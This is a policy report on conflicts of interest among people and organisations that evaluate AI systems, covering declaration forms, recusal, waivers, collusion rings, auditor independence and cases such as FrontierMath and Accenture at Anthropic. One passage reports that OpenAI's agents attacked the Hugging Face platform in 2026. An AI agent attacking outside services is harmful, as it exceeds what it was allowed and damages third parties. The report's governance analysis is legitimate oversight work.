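| Shares | Members declare current holdings above €10,000 in one company, or with at least 5% of its votes | Experts may hold none in affected companies, whatever the amount | Officials may hold up to $15,000 in listed shares of the companies affected and still work on a matter about specific companies |
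| Past work | Members declare the last five years | Experts declare the last five years | The statute has no look-back, but a separate impartiality rule covers the last year |
| Family | Spouse or registered partner, children, parents | Spouse or registered partner, and financially dependent children and parents | Spouse and minor children |
| Who sees the form | The public | The public | Agency ethics staff, for most outside advisers |

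The three rules on shareholdings have different effects. For the EU panel, the €10,000 threshold determines only what a member must declare. In the US, an official who holds more than $15,000 in shares needs special permission to take part, and taking part without it may be a crime. EFSA needs no threshold because it bans investments in the industries it affects. The ban covers EFSA's whole field, not only the product under review.

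The US exemption also applies only to publicly traded shares. A federal employee with $500 of stock in a private AI developer therefore does not qualify, while a colleague with $14,000 in a listed rival may. This is odd if the aim is to measure temptation, but there is a practical case for it, because nobody can look up what private shares are worth, and a small stake could become valuable after one funding round.

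For the same reason, the EU panel's €10,000 threshold is awkward to apply to shares in private companies. A former employee would have to value her own shares to decide whether to mention them. A form for AI reviewers can avoid this by asking about every direct holding in a developer, however small. Declaring a trivial holding takes a minute, and whoever assesses the form can ignore it.

The rules for the EU panel are stricter about jobs than about shares. The European Commission bars members from being employees or contractors of any AI provider during their two-year term. The regulation does not mention shares, so someone could leave a developer, keep her stock and join the panel if the Commission decided the stock was not a disqualifying conflict. An option agreement might count as a contract with the developer, but the text is unclear.

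EFSA classifies paid advisory work by its share of the adviser's income instead of by a fixed sum. Suppose a scientist earns €60,000 a year and sits on a company's advisory board. If the company pays her €2,000, about 3% of her income, she declares a membership. At €4,000, which is above 5%, EFSA treats the role as consultancy. At €16,000, which is above 25%, it counts as employment, and EFSA bans employment by industry. Percentages reflect dependence well, but they allow high earners to take large sums. An AI researcher who earns €500,000 could take €20,000 from a developer and stay below the 5% threshold. A form that asks for both the amount and its share of income could reveal such payments.

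Reviewers should have to declare interests from further back than the period for which a past job disqualifies them. EFSA's experts declare five years of activities, although most past ties disqualify them for only two. This lets screeners see older ties that may matter in combination. According to Uuk, the EU draft on appointed evaluators looked back 12 months and did not require them to declare anything. Uuk wants public declarations covering three years. That seems a reasonable minimum for AI, because former employees may hold equity for far longer than a year after they leave.

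### Are opinions a conflict of interest?

Suppose a biologist has signed open letters warning that AI will help people build weapons. A developer wants her removed from the team that will test its new model for this risk, saying she has already made up her mind.

The developer has a point. The reviewer may look foolish if the model turns out to be harmless. A school of thought can also provide its members with grants, jobs and friends, and a member who clears a model that the others consider dangerous may lose some of these. Taking a side may be enough to bias her, as with Moore and colleagues' volunteers. The same applies to a reviewer who has spent years calling such fears overblown.

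One argument against treating opinions as a conflict of interest is that almost anyone who can test a model for dangerous abilities has a view on how dangerous such models are. A reviewer may hold her view because of evidence from earlier tests, whereas shares in the developer give her a reason to want one answer whatever the evidence shows. Her opinions are already public, so declaring them adds little, and colleagues can challenge the reasons behind them, which they can't do with a shareholding. A rule against strong opinions would also let a developer disqualify its critics by citing their old articles.

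Forum AI does not require its experts to be non-partisan, only to understand the competing views and present them fairly. The company sells those experts' work, so it has an interest in a standard that well-known commentators can meet. Still, this standard has an advantage over neutrality, which nobody can check, because a client can judge whether an expert has described an opposing argument fairly.

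The US statute concerns financial interests, so an opinion alone does not trigger it. The European bodies go further, but they ask mainly about roles rather than beliefs. Candidates for the EU panel must declare expert testimony they gave for an organisation, and any position in which they "represented interests or defended an opinion" in the field. EFSA treats jobs at campaign groups and lobbying organisations the same way as jobs in industry.

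That is probably the right line for AI reviewers, with one addition. Someone who has publicly predicted how the model under review will perform should declare the prediction, because she would in effect be judging her own forecast. Grants and friendships that come from belonging to a school of thought should be declared under the ordinary headings for money and personal ties. For general views about risk, it makes more sense to choose reviewers who disagree with one another than to ask each of them to declare their views. There is also a legal reason for restraint in Europe, where data protection law gives extra protection to information about political opinions and philosophical beliefs.

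National loyalty is harder to screen for. Economisti Associati found that EFSA's policy did not explicitly mention national interests or political pressure, which some of the people they consulted saw as a growing risk. They advised EFSA to name the problem but admitted that it is hard to turn into a question on a form. The same difficulty arises when an employee of a government institute tests a foreign competitor's model, because asking whether they are loyal to their country would not produce a useful answer.

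### When to ask

Reviewers need to declare their interests more than once, because people change jobs and inherit shares. Members of the EU panel declare when they apply, again before appointment, and whenever their circumstances change. The Commission also considers possible conflicts each time it assigns a task. EFSA asks for a written declaration every year and a spoken one at the start of each meeting, about the items on that day's agenda. The spoken declaration is useful because a reviewer filling in a long form about a whole field may not think of a small consulting job that concerns the product under discussion.

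Reviewers of AI systems could follow the same pattern, with a full form on joining, a short question at each assignment and a duty to report changes within a few days. The short question might be "Has anything changed that connects you to this developer or its main rivals?" An evaluator who gets a job offer halfway through a test should report it when it arrives rather than wait for the next form.

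Raters cannot declare a tie to a developer at each assignment if they are not told whose model wrote the answer. The supplier can instead keep the forms raters filled in when they joined and have its software check them against each task. If a rater's brother works for a developer, the software never sends her tasks from that developer, and she never learns whose models she is judging.

### Checking what people declare

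EFSA's experience suggests that routine checks find little. It found six serious omissions in 2018–2022. Economisti Associati did not find this very reassuring, because EFSA checked only a small sample of declarations and only against documents such as the expert's own CV. Someone who leaves a consulting job off the declaration can leave it off the CV too, so the low number could mean either that EFSA's experts are honest or that its checks are weak.

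Checking declarations against outside records is better than relying on the declarations alone. The European Commission tells candidates for the EU panel that it will check publicly available information, such as their publications. A screener can compare declared jobs with professional profiles, conference biographies and the affiliations on old papers, which often show where someone worked in a given year. Acknowledgements in papers can also reveal funding and free computing that a reviewer forgot to mention.

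Co-authorship needs more care, because AI papers can have very long author lists. Brundage and colleagues' paper on auditing has 48 authors, and seven of their names also appear on the European Commission's list of panel members. An automatic search would link each of those seven to dozens of co-authors, some of whom they may hardly know. A screener could ignore most of those matches and look for repeated papers with the developer's staff, or a recent one with only a few authors. Even these matches don't prove a conflict by themselves, but they are a reason to ask the reviewer about the relationship.

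Private shareholdings are the hardest interest to verify. Only the developer has a full list of its shareholders, and asking it about one reviewer would reveal who is reviewing the model. The reviewer could instead show the screener her own equity statement or exit paperwork. This would confirm a holding she declares but not reveal one she hides. The best deterrent may be a signed statement that she has no other holdings, with dismissal if it proves false.

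### What to keep private

Public declarations let outsiders do some of the checking. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make this case against the United Nations' scientific panel on AI in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. The panel's first report, they write, named its funders but included no declarations of individual members' interests. They stress that this omission is not evidence of capture, but it leaves the public to take the members' independence on trust.

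Publishing declarations of interest makes sense for 60 prominent experts who advise a regulator. It would be excessive for a rater on an hourly wage, and it could lead to harassment of someone who decides which users lose their accounts. A fair rule is to publish more about people who have more influence over the result. Lead evaluators could publish their interests with their report, while raters' forms stay with a small screening team that tells project managers only which projects each rater may work on.

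Relatives also have privacy interests, and they did not apply for the role. The European Commission requires candidates to tell family members that it will collect their details and may publish them. It takes technical steps to keep the published forms out of search results, and promises to keep the data only for the panel's term of office. A developer or supplier could collect less, because screeners usually need to know that a reviewer's close relative works on the model, but not the relative's name or salary.

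### When a declaration costs money

All of these forms rely on people to tell the truth even when they may lose work by doing so. Suppose a rater who earns $3 per conversation recognises her neighbour six minutes into reviewing one. If she returns it, she loses the $3 and perhaps some of her standing with the supplier, which may track how many tasks she completes. If she carries on, probably nobody will find out. Freelance red-teamers risk more, since they could lose a whole project by declaring a tie.

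Even on the EU panel, an expert who declares a conflict may lose a fee, because members get paid for a task only if the Commission appoints them as its rapporteur or as a contributor. Most members work in academia and presumably have salaries to fall back on, unlike many contract reviewers.

No published study seems to show how often contract reviewers keep quiet for this reason, but the remedy is cheap. The supplier can pay for the time spent, offer another task immediately and leave recusals out of the rater's performance score. For a red-teamer who loses a whole project, it could pay a small cancellation fee or put her first in line for the next one. Some people will use the button to skip dull or upsetting tasks. The supplier can watch for unusually high rates without demanding proof each time, since one needless skip does far less harm than a decision by someone with a grudge against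 the user. It can also compare how often hourly and per-task raters step aside from similar work. If the hourly raters do so much more often, some of the per-task raters are probably keeping quiet because of how they are paid.

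## Deciding who may review what

After a reviewer declares an interest, someone has to decide what she may still work on. The options are to disclose the interest and let her continue, give her a smaller role, add a second reader without a conflict, keep her away from particular items, or exclude her from the whole review. Most of the precedents come from scientific peer review, where the best-qualified people also tend to know those whose work they judge. AI reviewers differ in that they judge a company that may be paying them, whereas scientists mostly judge rivals and colleagues.

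### From disclosure to exclusion

Disclosure takes almost no effort and excludes no experts. But experiments suggest that readers don't know how far to discount a conflicted person's verdict, so disclosure is enough only for small interests, such as a few hundred dollars' worth of the developer's shares inside an index fund. It is also the only option left when nobody can remove the conflict. METR says it mitigates conflicts where possible and discloses any others in its reports on companies.

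A reviewer with a limited role contributes what she knows but does not decide. For example, an engineer who built a model's refusal filter could explain to the evaluators how it works and where it might fail, and they would judge whether it is good enough. This uses the experience that created her conflict. She might steer them away from a weakness, so someone else needs to be able to check what she tells them.

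When an expert has a conflict of interest, a second reader without one can judge the same material before seeing the expert's verdict, and a third person can settle any disagreement. This doubles the work on those items, but it lets the expert keep reviewing and shows how far her scores differ from other people's. It suits raters better than red-teamers, since a second reader may not notice that a red-teamer stopped looking too early.

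Recusal from one item removes the reviewer's influence over that item and keeps her for the rest, but it works only if the items are separate. If five models are competing for a government contract, a reviewer with shares in one of the developers could help it by marking down the other four, so she would have to be excluded from the whole review. Exclusion is also the obvious response when a review covers a single model and the lead evaluator owns a large stake in its developer. Exclusion gives the most protection, but the review loses expertise, and people who want the work have a reason to hide their interests.

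### Recusal at the National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks panels of outside scientists to score applications for medical research funding. *Managing Conflict of Interest in NIH Peer Review of Grants and Contracts* describes two kinds of recusal. A reviewer who is "out of the room" serves on the panel but may not see, discuss or score a particular application, while one who is "out of meeting" may not serve on the panel.

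For research grants, most conflicts only require a reviewer to leave the room while the application is discussed. These conflicts include working at the applicant's institution, a recent job interview there, a collaboration with a leading member of the project in the past three years, and more than $10,000 in shares and fees. Reviewers must miss the entire meeting if they have a major role in an application or would gain directly from its funding.

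Any conflict keeps a contract reviewer out of the meeting, probably because the bidders all want the same contract, so a low score for one helps the others. An AI rater who scores one model's answers against a guide is much like a grant reviewer. A rater who picks the better of two models' answers is closer to a contract reviewer, because she can favour one developer by voting against another. The stricter contract rule makes sense for those comparisons and for any ranking of models.

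NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services, wrote the regulations behind NIH's rules. It assumes that people who regularly serve on a panel together may not be objective about one another's work, so it requires a different panel to review a member's application. Safety teams at AI companies could adopt the same rule. If one member of a team built a safeguard, another team would be a better choice to review it, because recusing her still leaves her close colleagues to judge it.

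*NIH Conflict of Interest* (2007), from GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how recusal is meant to work. Reviewers list their conflicts on a form before the meeting. They generally don't receive documents about applications where they have a conflict, and must destroy any they already have. They leave the room during the discussion until an assistant calls them back, and afterwards sign a second form confirming that they stayed out. Software now prevents reviewers from submitting critiques or scores until they have completed the first form, according to NIH's *Pre-Meeting Conflict of Interest Certification*.

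GAO examined the procedures but not whether anyone followed them, so its report isn't evidence that recusal worked. It did find a weakness in the rules for NIH's own senior staff. One passage of the policy manual required employees looking for another job to recuse themselves in writing, while another let them withdraw without putting it in writing. An unwritten recusal is easy to forget and hard to check. When people review AI systems online, the equivalent of leaving the room is losing access to the files, the scores and the team's messages.

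NIH also relies on the rest of the panel. Spotila (2017), in *NIH's management of conflict of interest*, quotes an official who said that the agency trains its staff and panel chairs to notice when one reviewer disagrees with the others, and that the group then discusses why. This discussion can expose weak reasons, but when the panel is reviewing an AI system, the reviewer who disagrees may be the only one who noticed a dangerous answer. A panel should therefore not treat disagreement as a sign of bias.

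### Lead auditors and recent employees

Brundage and colleagues apply a similar range of responses to AI audits. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the audited company and require others on the audit to disclose theirs. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, as in financial auditing. They accept that a long cooling-off period might exclude too many people because the field is so small. In that case, recent employees of AI companies could join a larger audit as subcontractors with "a very specific technical remit".

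For example, a former employee might check whether the developer's records of its training runs are complete. The lead auditor would decide what else to test, how much weight to give the former employee's result and what the report concludes. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should justify any such departure from normal practice and disclose it prominently.

They acknowledge that a lead auditor with no equity could act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They note that this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rules, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that research on financial auditing has linked to better results. A signature would make the lead accountable for the findings, though it would not stop the lead from acting as a front. A simple extra test is to ask the lead to explain the main findings without the subcontractor in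 the room.

A narrow task can still decide the outcome. If the developer's release depends on whether its model can help someone grow a virus, the person who runs that one test has more influence than colleagues with broader duties. Whoever assigns the roles should consider how much depends on a task as well as how narrow it is. A narrow role can also waste a former employee's knowledge of where the problems are likely to be. She could give the lead auditor a written list of suggested tests at the start, and the lead could record which ones the team ran.

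### Clean teams

Brundage and colleagues also borrow the idea of a clean team from company mergers. When two competitors plan to merge, each needs information about the other's prices and customers, but their sales managers should not see it in case the deal collapses. A clean team reads the confidential material and takes no part in decisions that the material could distort. The managers get only a summary, such as the total savings the merger would bring.

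AI reviewers may learn that an unreleased model is much better, or much more dangerous, than outsiders expect. They could use this to trade shares or to advise a rival developer, and Brundage and colleagues note that several AI companies sharing auditors raises concerns about information passing between them. An evaluation firm could set up a clean team in four steps:

- It names the few people who may see the developer's confidential material.
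- It keeps that material on a separate system that their colleagues cannot open.
- It agrees with the developer what may leave the team, such as a finding and the confidence behind it, but no code or training data.
- It keeps the team's members off work for rival developers, and away from investment decisions, until the information is public or out of date.

A clean team prevents the misuse of information, but it does not make its members impartial. A member who owns shares in the developer is still as likely to be biased, and colleagues outside the team are less able to notice because they cannot see the evidence. Members of a clean team therefore need stricter screening than other reviewers. The agreement also has to let the team report any serious danger it finds to the people who write the conclusions, so that the developer cannot use the arrangement to hide bad results.

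### An invented pool of 40 reviewers

A supplier might have 40 reviewers and 300 answers to review from one developer's model. Three people must read each answer, which makes 900 readings. Six of the reviewers hold shares in the developer, four helped build the model and three are in job talks with the company. Two people fall into two of these groups, so 11 reviewers have a conflict and 29 do not.

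If software picks three reviewers at random for each answer, it can form 9,880 different panels. Of these, 1,595 have exactly two conflicted members, because there are 55 ways to choose two of the 11 conflicted reviewers and 29 ways to choose the third person from the others. Another 165 panels consist entirely of conflicted reviewers, so conflicted reviewers outnumber the others on 1,760 panels, or about 18%. If each panel decides by majority vote, they would hold the majority on about 53 of the 300 answers.

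If the supplier instead averages the scores, and we assume that each conflicted reviewer gives one point too many on a ten-point scale, the pool's average would rise by 11/40 of a point, or 0.275. A model that deserved 6.8 would then score about 7.1, and a developer that had promised to release only models scoring at least 7 could release it.

Each person can do 10 readings a day, so all 40 would finish in 2.25 days and the 29 without conflicts would finish in 3.1. Excluding the 11 with conflicts would therefore remove the problem and delay the work by less than a day. The supplier should exclude them unless one has expertise that nobody else in the pool has. For a job ten times as large, the delay would be more than eight days, and the supplier might consider a milder response.

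One option is to have the software put no more than one conflicted reviewer on any panel, so that no panel has a conflicted majority. The 11 conflicted reviewers would do about 248 readings in 2.25 days. That is fewer than the 300 answers, so no two of them would need to read the same answer, and the job would take no longer. But the average score would still rise by 0.275, because the same people would do the same number of readings. The supplier would have to use a majority vote instead of the average, or take the middle of the three scores, which always lies within the range of the two unconflicted ones.

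The 11 also need different treatment afterwards. The four who helped build the model can still explain how it works. The three in job talks can return some time after the talks fail, though a rejected applicant might hold a grudge. The six shareholders could review another developer's model, but if that developer is a direct rival, they might gain from scoring its model harshly.

### Automatic checks and collusion rings

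Large machine-learning conferences have too many reviewers to screen by hand. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the biggest, received more than 21,000 papers in its most recent cycle. Authors and reviewers list their jobs, relatives, advisers and publications in an online profile, and software uses the profiles to keep people with conflicts away from each other's papers. NeurIPS (2026) counts shared employers and co-authors from the last three years as conflicts. ACL Rolling Review, which serves a group of language-technology conferences, counts co-authors from the last five (*Declaring A Conflict Of Interest*, 2022). Some conflicts still emerge later. CoRL, a robotics conference, tells reviewers who find one in an assigned paper to report it immediately so that somebody else can take over (*instruction for reviewers*).

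These checks depend on honest profiles. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described in Communications of the ACM how a group of researchers had cheated at a conference where reviewers could bid for the papers they wanted to review. The colluders told one another the titles of their supposedly anonymous papers, hid their conflicts, bid for each other's papers (sometimes from duplicate accounts), and wrote glowing reviews. Littman did not name the conference, so outsiders cannot check his account, but Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* reported that three conferences in 2019 had found evidence of such practices.

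Xing and Brian describe a newer version in which strangers find partners through public posts on social media. The partners have never worked or published together, so even an honest profile would reveal no conflict. Xing and Brian argue that the deals last because authors can read the reviews they receive, conferences recur every few months, and the group remembers who kept their word. If two partners dealt only once, each would do better to break the promise, because a reviewer's praise for her partner's paper does not affect what the partner writes about hers.

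Colluding reviewers are difficult to detect from their bids on papers. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) tested existing fraud-detection methods on two realistic datasets. In one of them, undetected colluders could get assigned to up to 30% of their partners' papers. In Xing and Brian's simulation, collusion displaced 70 honest papers but hardly changed the average quality of the accepted ones. A supplier that monitors only its average scores could miss the same kind of harm.

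Conferences can also change how they assign papers. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies assignments that contain no cycles. In a cycle of three, Ann reviews Ben's paper, Ben reviews Carla's and Carla reviews Ann's. A conference that bans cycles of up to three people can still miss a ring of four. Random assignment makes colluders less likely to get the papers they want. It also weakens their trust in one another, because they can't tell whether a partner never bid on a paper or bid and didn't get it. But it matches reviewers to papers less well, a loss that Xing and Brian put at 5–15%, citing earlier research.

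Raters of AI systems don't usually submit models of their own, so they have less opportunity to trade favorable reviews. The risk is greater among outside evaluators, who may assess each other's benchmarks or methods. The Association for Information Systems (AIS, 2026) describes a similar problem at academic journals, where an editor can handle a colleague's paper while the colleague handles hers. Journal software usually doesn't flag this, and no single journal can detect it when the two papers are at different journals. AIS suggests that a trusted third party, possibly an ethics ombudsman, could combine the journals' records. AI evaluators could do the same, but a simpler precaution is to assign work at random among qualified people rather than let them choose it.

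### Who decides, and how to appeal

Reviewers should not decide whether they have a conflict of interest, because people underestimate their own bias. The developer should not decide either, since it could exclude its critics. The project manager knows the work best but also has a deadline to meet. At NIH, the official who runs a panel decides whether a reviewer has a conflict, but under the HHS regulations only the agency's director, or someone acting for the director, can waive one. An AI supplier could copy this by letting a small screening team make ordinary decisions and sending waiver requests to somebody outside the project.

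Developers have started to share some of this power. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, the power to approve its choice of external reviewers for its risk reports. Anthropic still proposes the reviewers, so the trust's approval is more useful for blocking bad choices than for finding good ones.

Some conflicts, such as a past relationship with somebody on the developer's team, are too private to explain to a manager. ICML (2026), another large machine-learning conference, lets people disclose such conflicts only to the program chairs, who can ask an integrity chair to make confidential inquiries if they have doubts. People also invent conflicts to keep an unwelcome reviewer away from their work, and ICML may reject all the papers of anyone who does this. A developer whose AI system is under review might likewise exaggerate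 a critic's ties to a rival. The developer should have to provide evidence, and the screening team should ask the critic for her side before deciding.

There seems to be no published procedure for people who review AI systems to appeal a conflict-of-interest decision. The nearest precedent is at NeurIPS, where people suspected of collusion can respond to the accusation, but the program chairs' decision is then final because they have so little time. A reviewer with an ordinary conflict has done nothing wrong and deserves more than a chance to respond before a final decision.

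A reviewer who is excluded should get the reasons in writing and a few days to appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. She might argue that the facts are wrong because she has sold the shares, that her interest has nothing to do with this task, or that a second reader would be enough to guard against bias. She should stay off the item in the meantime, but the appeal needs to end before the review does. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to remove her could do so by delaying the appeal. Colleagues should also be able to appeal a decision to let someone take part.

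NIH does not tell applicants whether a particular reviewer had a conflict. This protects the reviewer's privacy, but Spotila complained that it also keeps outsiders from judging whether the process was fair. An AI supplier could publish the number of conflicts, recusals and waivers on each project without naming anyone.

### What a waiver must record

HHS allows a waiver for a real conflict only if there is no other practical way to get the expert advice and the conflict is not so substantial that it is likely to affect the integrity of that advice. If there is only an appearance of a conflict, HHS allows a waiver if the review would otherwise be difficult or impractical and its integrity would not suffer.

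The condition about alternatives is easier to check. A manager can show that she approached five other virologists and that none was free, but almost anyone who wants a waiver will say that the conflict is unlikely to do harm. A strong need for an expert does not make her less biased either, so a waiver should also come with conditions. For an AI review, it should record:

- the interest, with its approximate value and dates
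- the exact work that the waiver covers
- the other people the manager approached, and why they could not do it
- the reasons for thinking that the interest will not distort the result
- the conditions, such as a second reader or no vote on the conclusion
- who granted it, when it expires and who will hear about it

In the invented pool, one of the six shareholders might be the only virologist. Her waiver could let her score 30 answers about growing viruses but bar her from taking part in the final judgement on the model. A second virologist, from outside the pool, would check ten of her scores. The waiver would expire when the project ends, so the next manager would have to look for an alternative again. If the report relies on her scores, it should mention the waiver.

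### Signs that the rules are failing

Routine waivers are the easiest warning sign to spot. If the supplier granted waivers to nine of its 11 conflicted reviewers, its rule would exclude hardly anyone. A high approval rate may also mean that only people with strong cases apply, so it helps to read the reasons given for each waiver. Identical wording in every waiver suggests that nobody is considering each case. Repeated waivers for the same expert suggest that the supplier needs to recruit another expert.

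Late recusals are more ambiguous. A reviewer who steps aside halfway through may have just received a job offer, or may have an old interest that the form didn't cover. Either way, the supplier should set aside the scores that the conflict could have affected and have someone else read those answers. A manager may also misuse the rules to suppress a dangerous result, for example by first objecting to a safety researcher's conflict in the week she reports the result, even though she declared the conflict months earlier.

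For deliberately hiding an interest, AIS recommends penalties that depend on how serious the failure was, from a warning or training to removal from a role and notifying the person's employer. Heavy penalties for honest mistakes would make people less willing to report a conflict they had forgotten.

The most direct sign that conflicts of interest are affecting reviews is a difference in scores between reviewers who declared an interest and those who did not. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) mentions a similar check at conferences, which looks for reviewers who give particular authors unusually high scores. Comparing reviewers with and without a declared interest is fair only if software assigns the answers at random, because otherwise one group may get better answers to score.

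Comparing the scores of conflicted reviewers with those of others also has limited power in a small pool. Suppose individual reviewers' average scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. With 11 conflicted reviewers and 29 others, a gap of at least half a point between the groups would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The supplier would probably notice a leniency of one point but could easily miss one of 0.3. It could combine several projects to find smaller effects. Even then, anyone who hid an interest would be counted in the group without conflicts, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

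## Conflicts of the organisation that supplies the reviewers

A reviewer who owns no shares in a developer and knows nobody who works there may still have a reason to review it leniently, because her employer needs its business. Her declaration form would not show this. If the developer provides half of her firm's income, her colleagues could lose their jobs after a harsh report, and the manager who edits her draft knows it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor has to wonder whether its business will dry up after an unfavourable report.

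Screeners need to ask about the organisation as well as each reviewer. They need to know who chose the organisation, who pays it, what else it sells to the developer, and who can stop it from publishing.

### Influence without payment

A developer can have power over an evaluator even if it does not pay them. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and evaluators hope to be invited back. Dave Kasten, head of policy at the evaluator Palisade Research, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A developer could punish a critical report by giving the evaluator less time with the next model.

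METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, have been open about this pressure. They investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. According to Reuters, the work was planned for two days at OpenAI but took six, over three visits. The researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

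METR told CNBC that it took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, so a rule about fees would not have removed the pressure. The public would also lose something if developers stopped inviting investigators, so the worry was not especially selfish. A better remedy would be to require developers to grant access, through a long contract or by law, so that they could not respond to one critical report by shutting out the next evaluator.

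### The rules after Enron

Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for much longer. Their best-known failure involved Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Koivula and Tlaie argue that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

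Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. For companies listed on American stock markets, the Act:

- bars the auditor from selling the same client certain other services, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit and the design of financial computer systems
- makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for approving any other services in advance
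- requires the lead audit partner to leave the client after five years
- bars a firm from auditing a company if one of its top executives worked on that audit for the firm in the previous year
- forbids the company's executives to coerce or mislead the auditor
- set up a regulator to inspect audit firms, funded largely by a compulsory fee on listed companies.

Separate American rules forbid fees that depend on what the auditor finds. The company still pays for its own audit, so the reforms did not end the basic conflict. They mainly took the choice of auditor away from the managers whose accounts the auditor checks.

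Most of this could apply to AI. An evaluator that helped a developer design its safeguards should not then test them, for the same reason that an auditor should not check its own bookkeeping. A committee of independent directors, rather than the team that wants to release the model, could hire the evaluator. Anthropic needs its Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval for external reviewers, which is a step in that direction.

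Other auditing rules limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, a firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for two years running must tell the client's board and consider an outside review of its work. After five such years it must normally resign. British rules are stricter and bar a firm from auditing a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of its income. For unlisted companies, the limit is 15%.

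These limits would be hard to meet in AI because there are so few large developers. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. An evaluator paid equally by all six, with no other clients, would get 16.7% of its income from each, which is above even the looser limit. A rule that excluded nearly every specialist evaluator would leave the work to large consulting firms.

A large firm can also pass the test and still have a serious conflict. Enron's $52 million was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so neither limit would have applied. But Enron mattered a great deal to the partners and office that handled it. For AI evaluators, it would make more sense to measure dependence in the unit that does the work and to check whether the lead evaluator's pay depends on keeping the client. A small specialist that goes over the limit could disclose the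 share of its income that comes from each developer and have another organisation check its report before publication.

### FrontierMath

An organisation's dependence on a developer can affect a test before anyone marks an answer. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, released FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch posted a new version of its paper that acknowledged OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

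The following month Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, explained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, and had not named the company. OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and Epoch was keeping back a separate set to check for such training. Besiroglu said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

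There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed the score was genuine, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and measured a score of about 10%. Epoch offered several innocent explanations for the difference. OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better tools, and the two tests used different versions of the problem set. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

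So the gap does not show that anyone cheated. But people who saw the 25% figure in December had no good way to judge it, because few knew that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. Screening the individual mathematicians would not have helped, since they had written the problems honestly and some did not know who the client was.

FrontierMath answers are mostly numbers or formulas that software can check, which leaves little room for lenient marking, so the remedies concern the contract. An organisation that builds a test with a developer's money should insist on naming the developer publicly from the start, and should tell contributors who the funder is before they agree to take part. It should get any promise not to train on the problems in writing, and keep a hidden set of problems large enough to show whether the developer broke that promise. If the developer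 refuses to be named, the organisation should turn down the money.

### AEF-1 and the open letter

A small evaluator has little chance of winning such terms alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Evaluators may do better if they all ask for the same terms.

One attempt is AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted. Conrad Stosz, who works for the evaluator Transluce, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind the standard. AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions", according to NPR, and includes questions about evaluation conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio's answers showed how little time it had with OpenAI's Astra model.

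The case shows that a disclosure standard is useful but limited. Readers learned that the evaluation was rushed, but OpenAI still had an outside evaluation from a respected organisation. The standard would be stronger if evaluators who had adopted it refused work below a stated minimum, though a developer could then hire an evaluator who had not adopted it.

In September 2026 a group of evaluators and researchers published an open letter about embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* gives the letter's minimum conditions for independence. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with them, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings. Reuters, which counted more than 200 signatories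 by October, reported that they also wanted evaluators to control their own findings, get broad access and have protection from retaliation.

These conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator, provided that the fee does not depend on the result. This is a realistic compromise, about as strict as the rules for financial auditing. The condition on other business is more demanding, and it was directly relevant to an appointment that Anthropic announced the day the letter came out.

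### Accenture at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. Six days later Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as the first. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, which would include red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what embedded evaluators should see, or how they should report. It would pay Accenture directly for now, but thought the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

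Accenture was already a business partner of Anthropic. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies run a joint business group under an agreement announced in December 2025. The group's purpose is to get more businesses to use Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation work addressed the possible conflict. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

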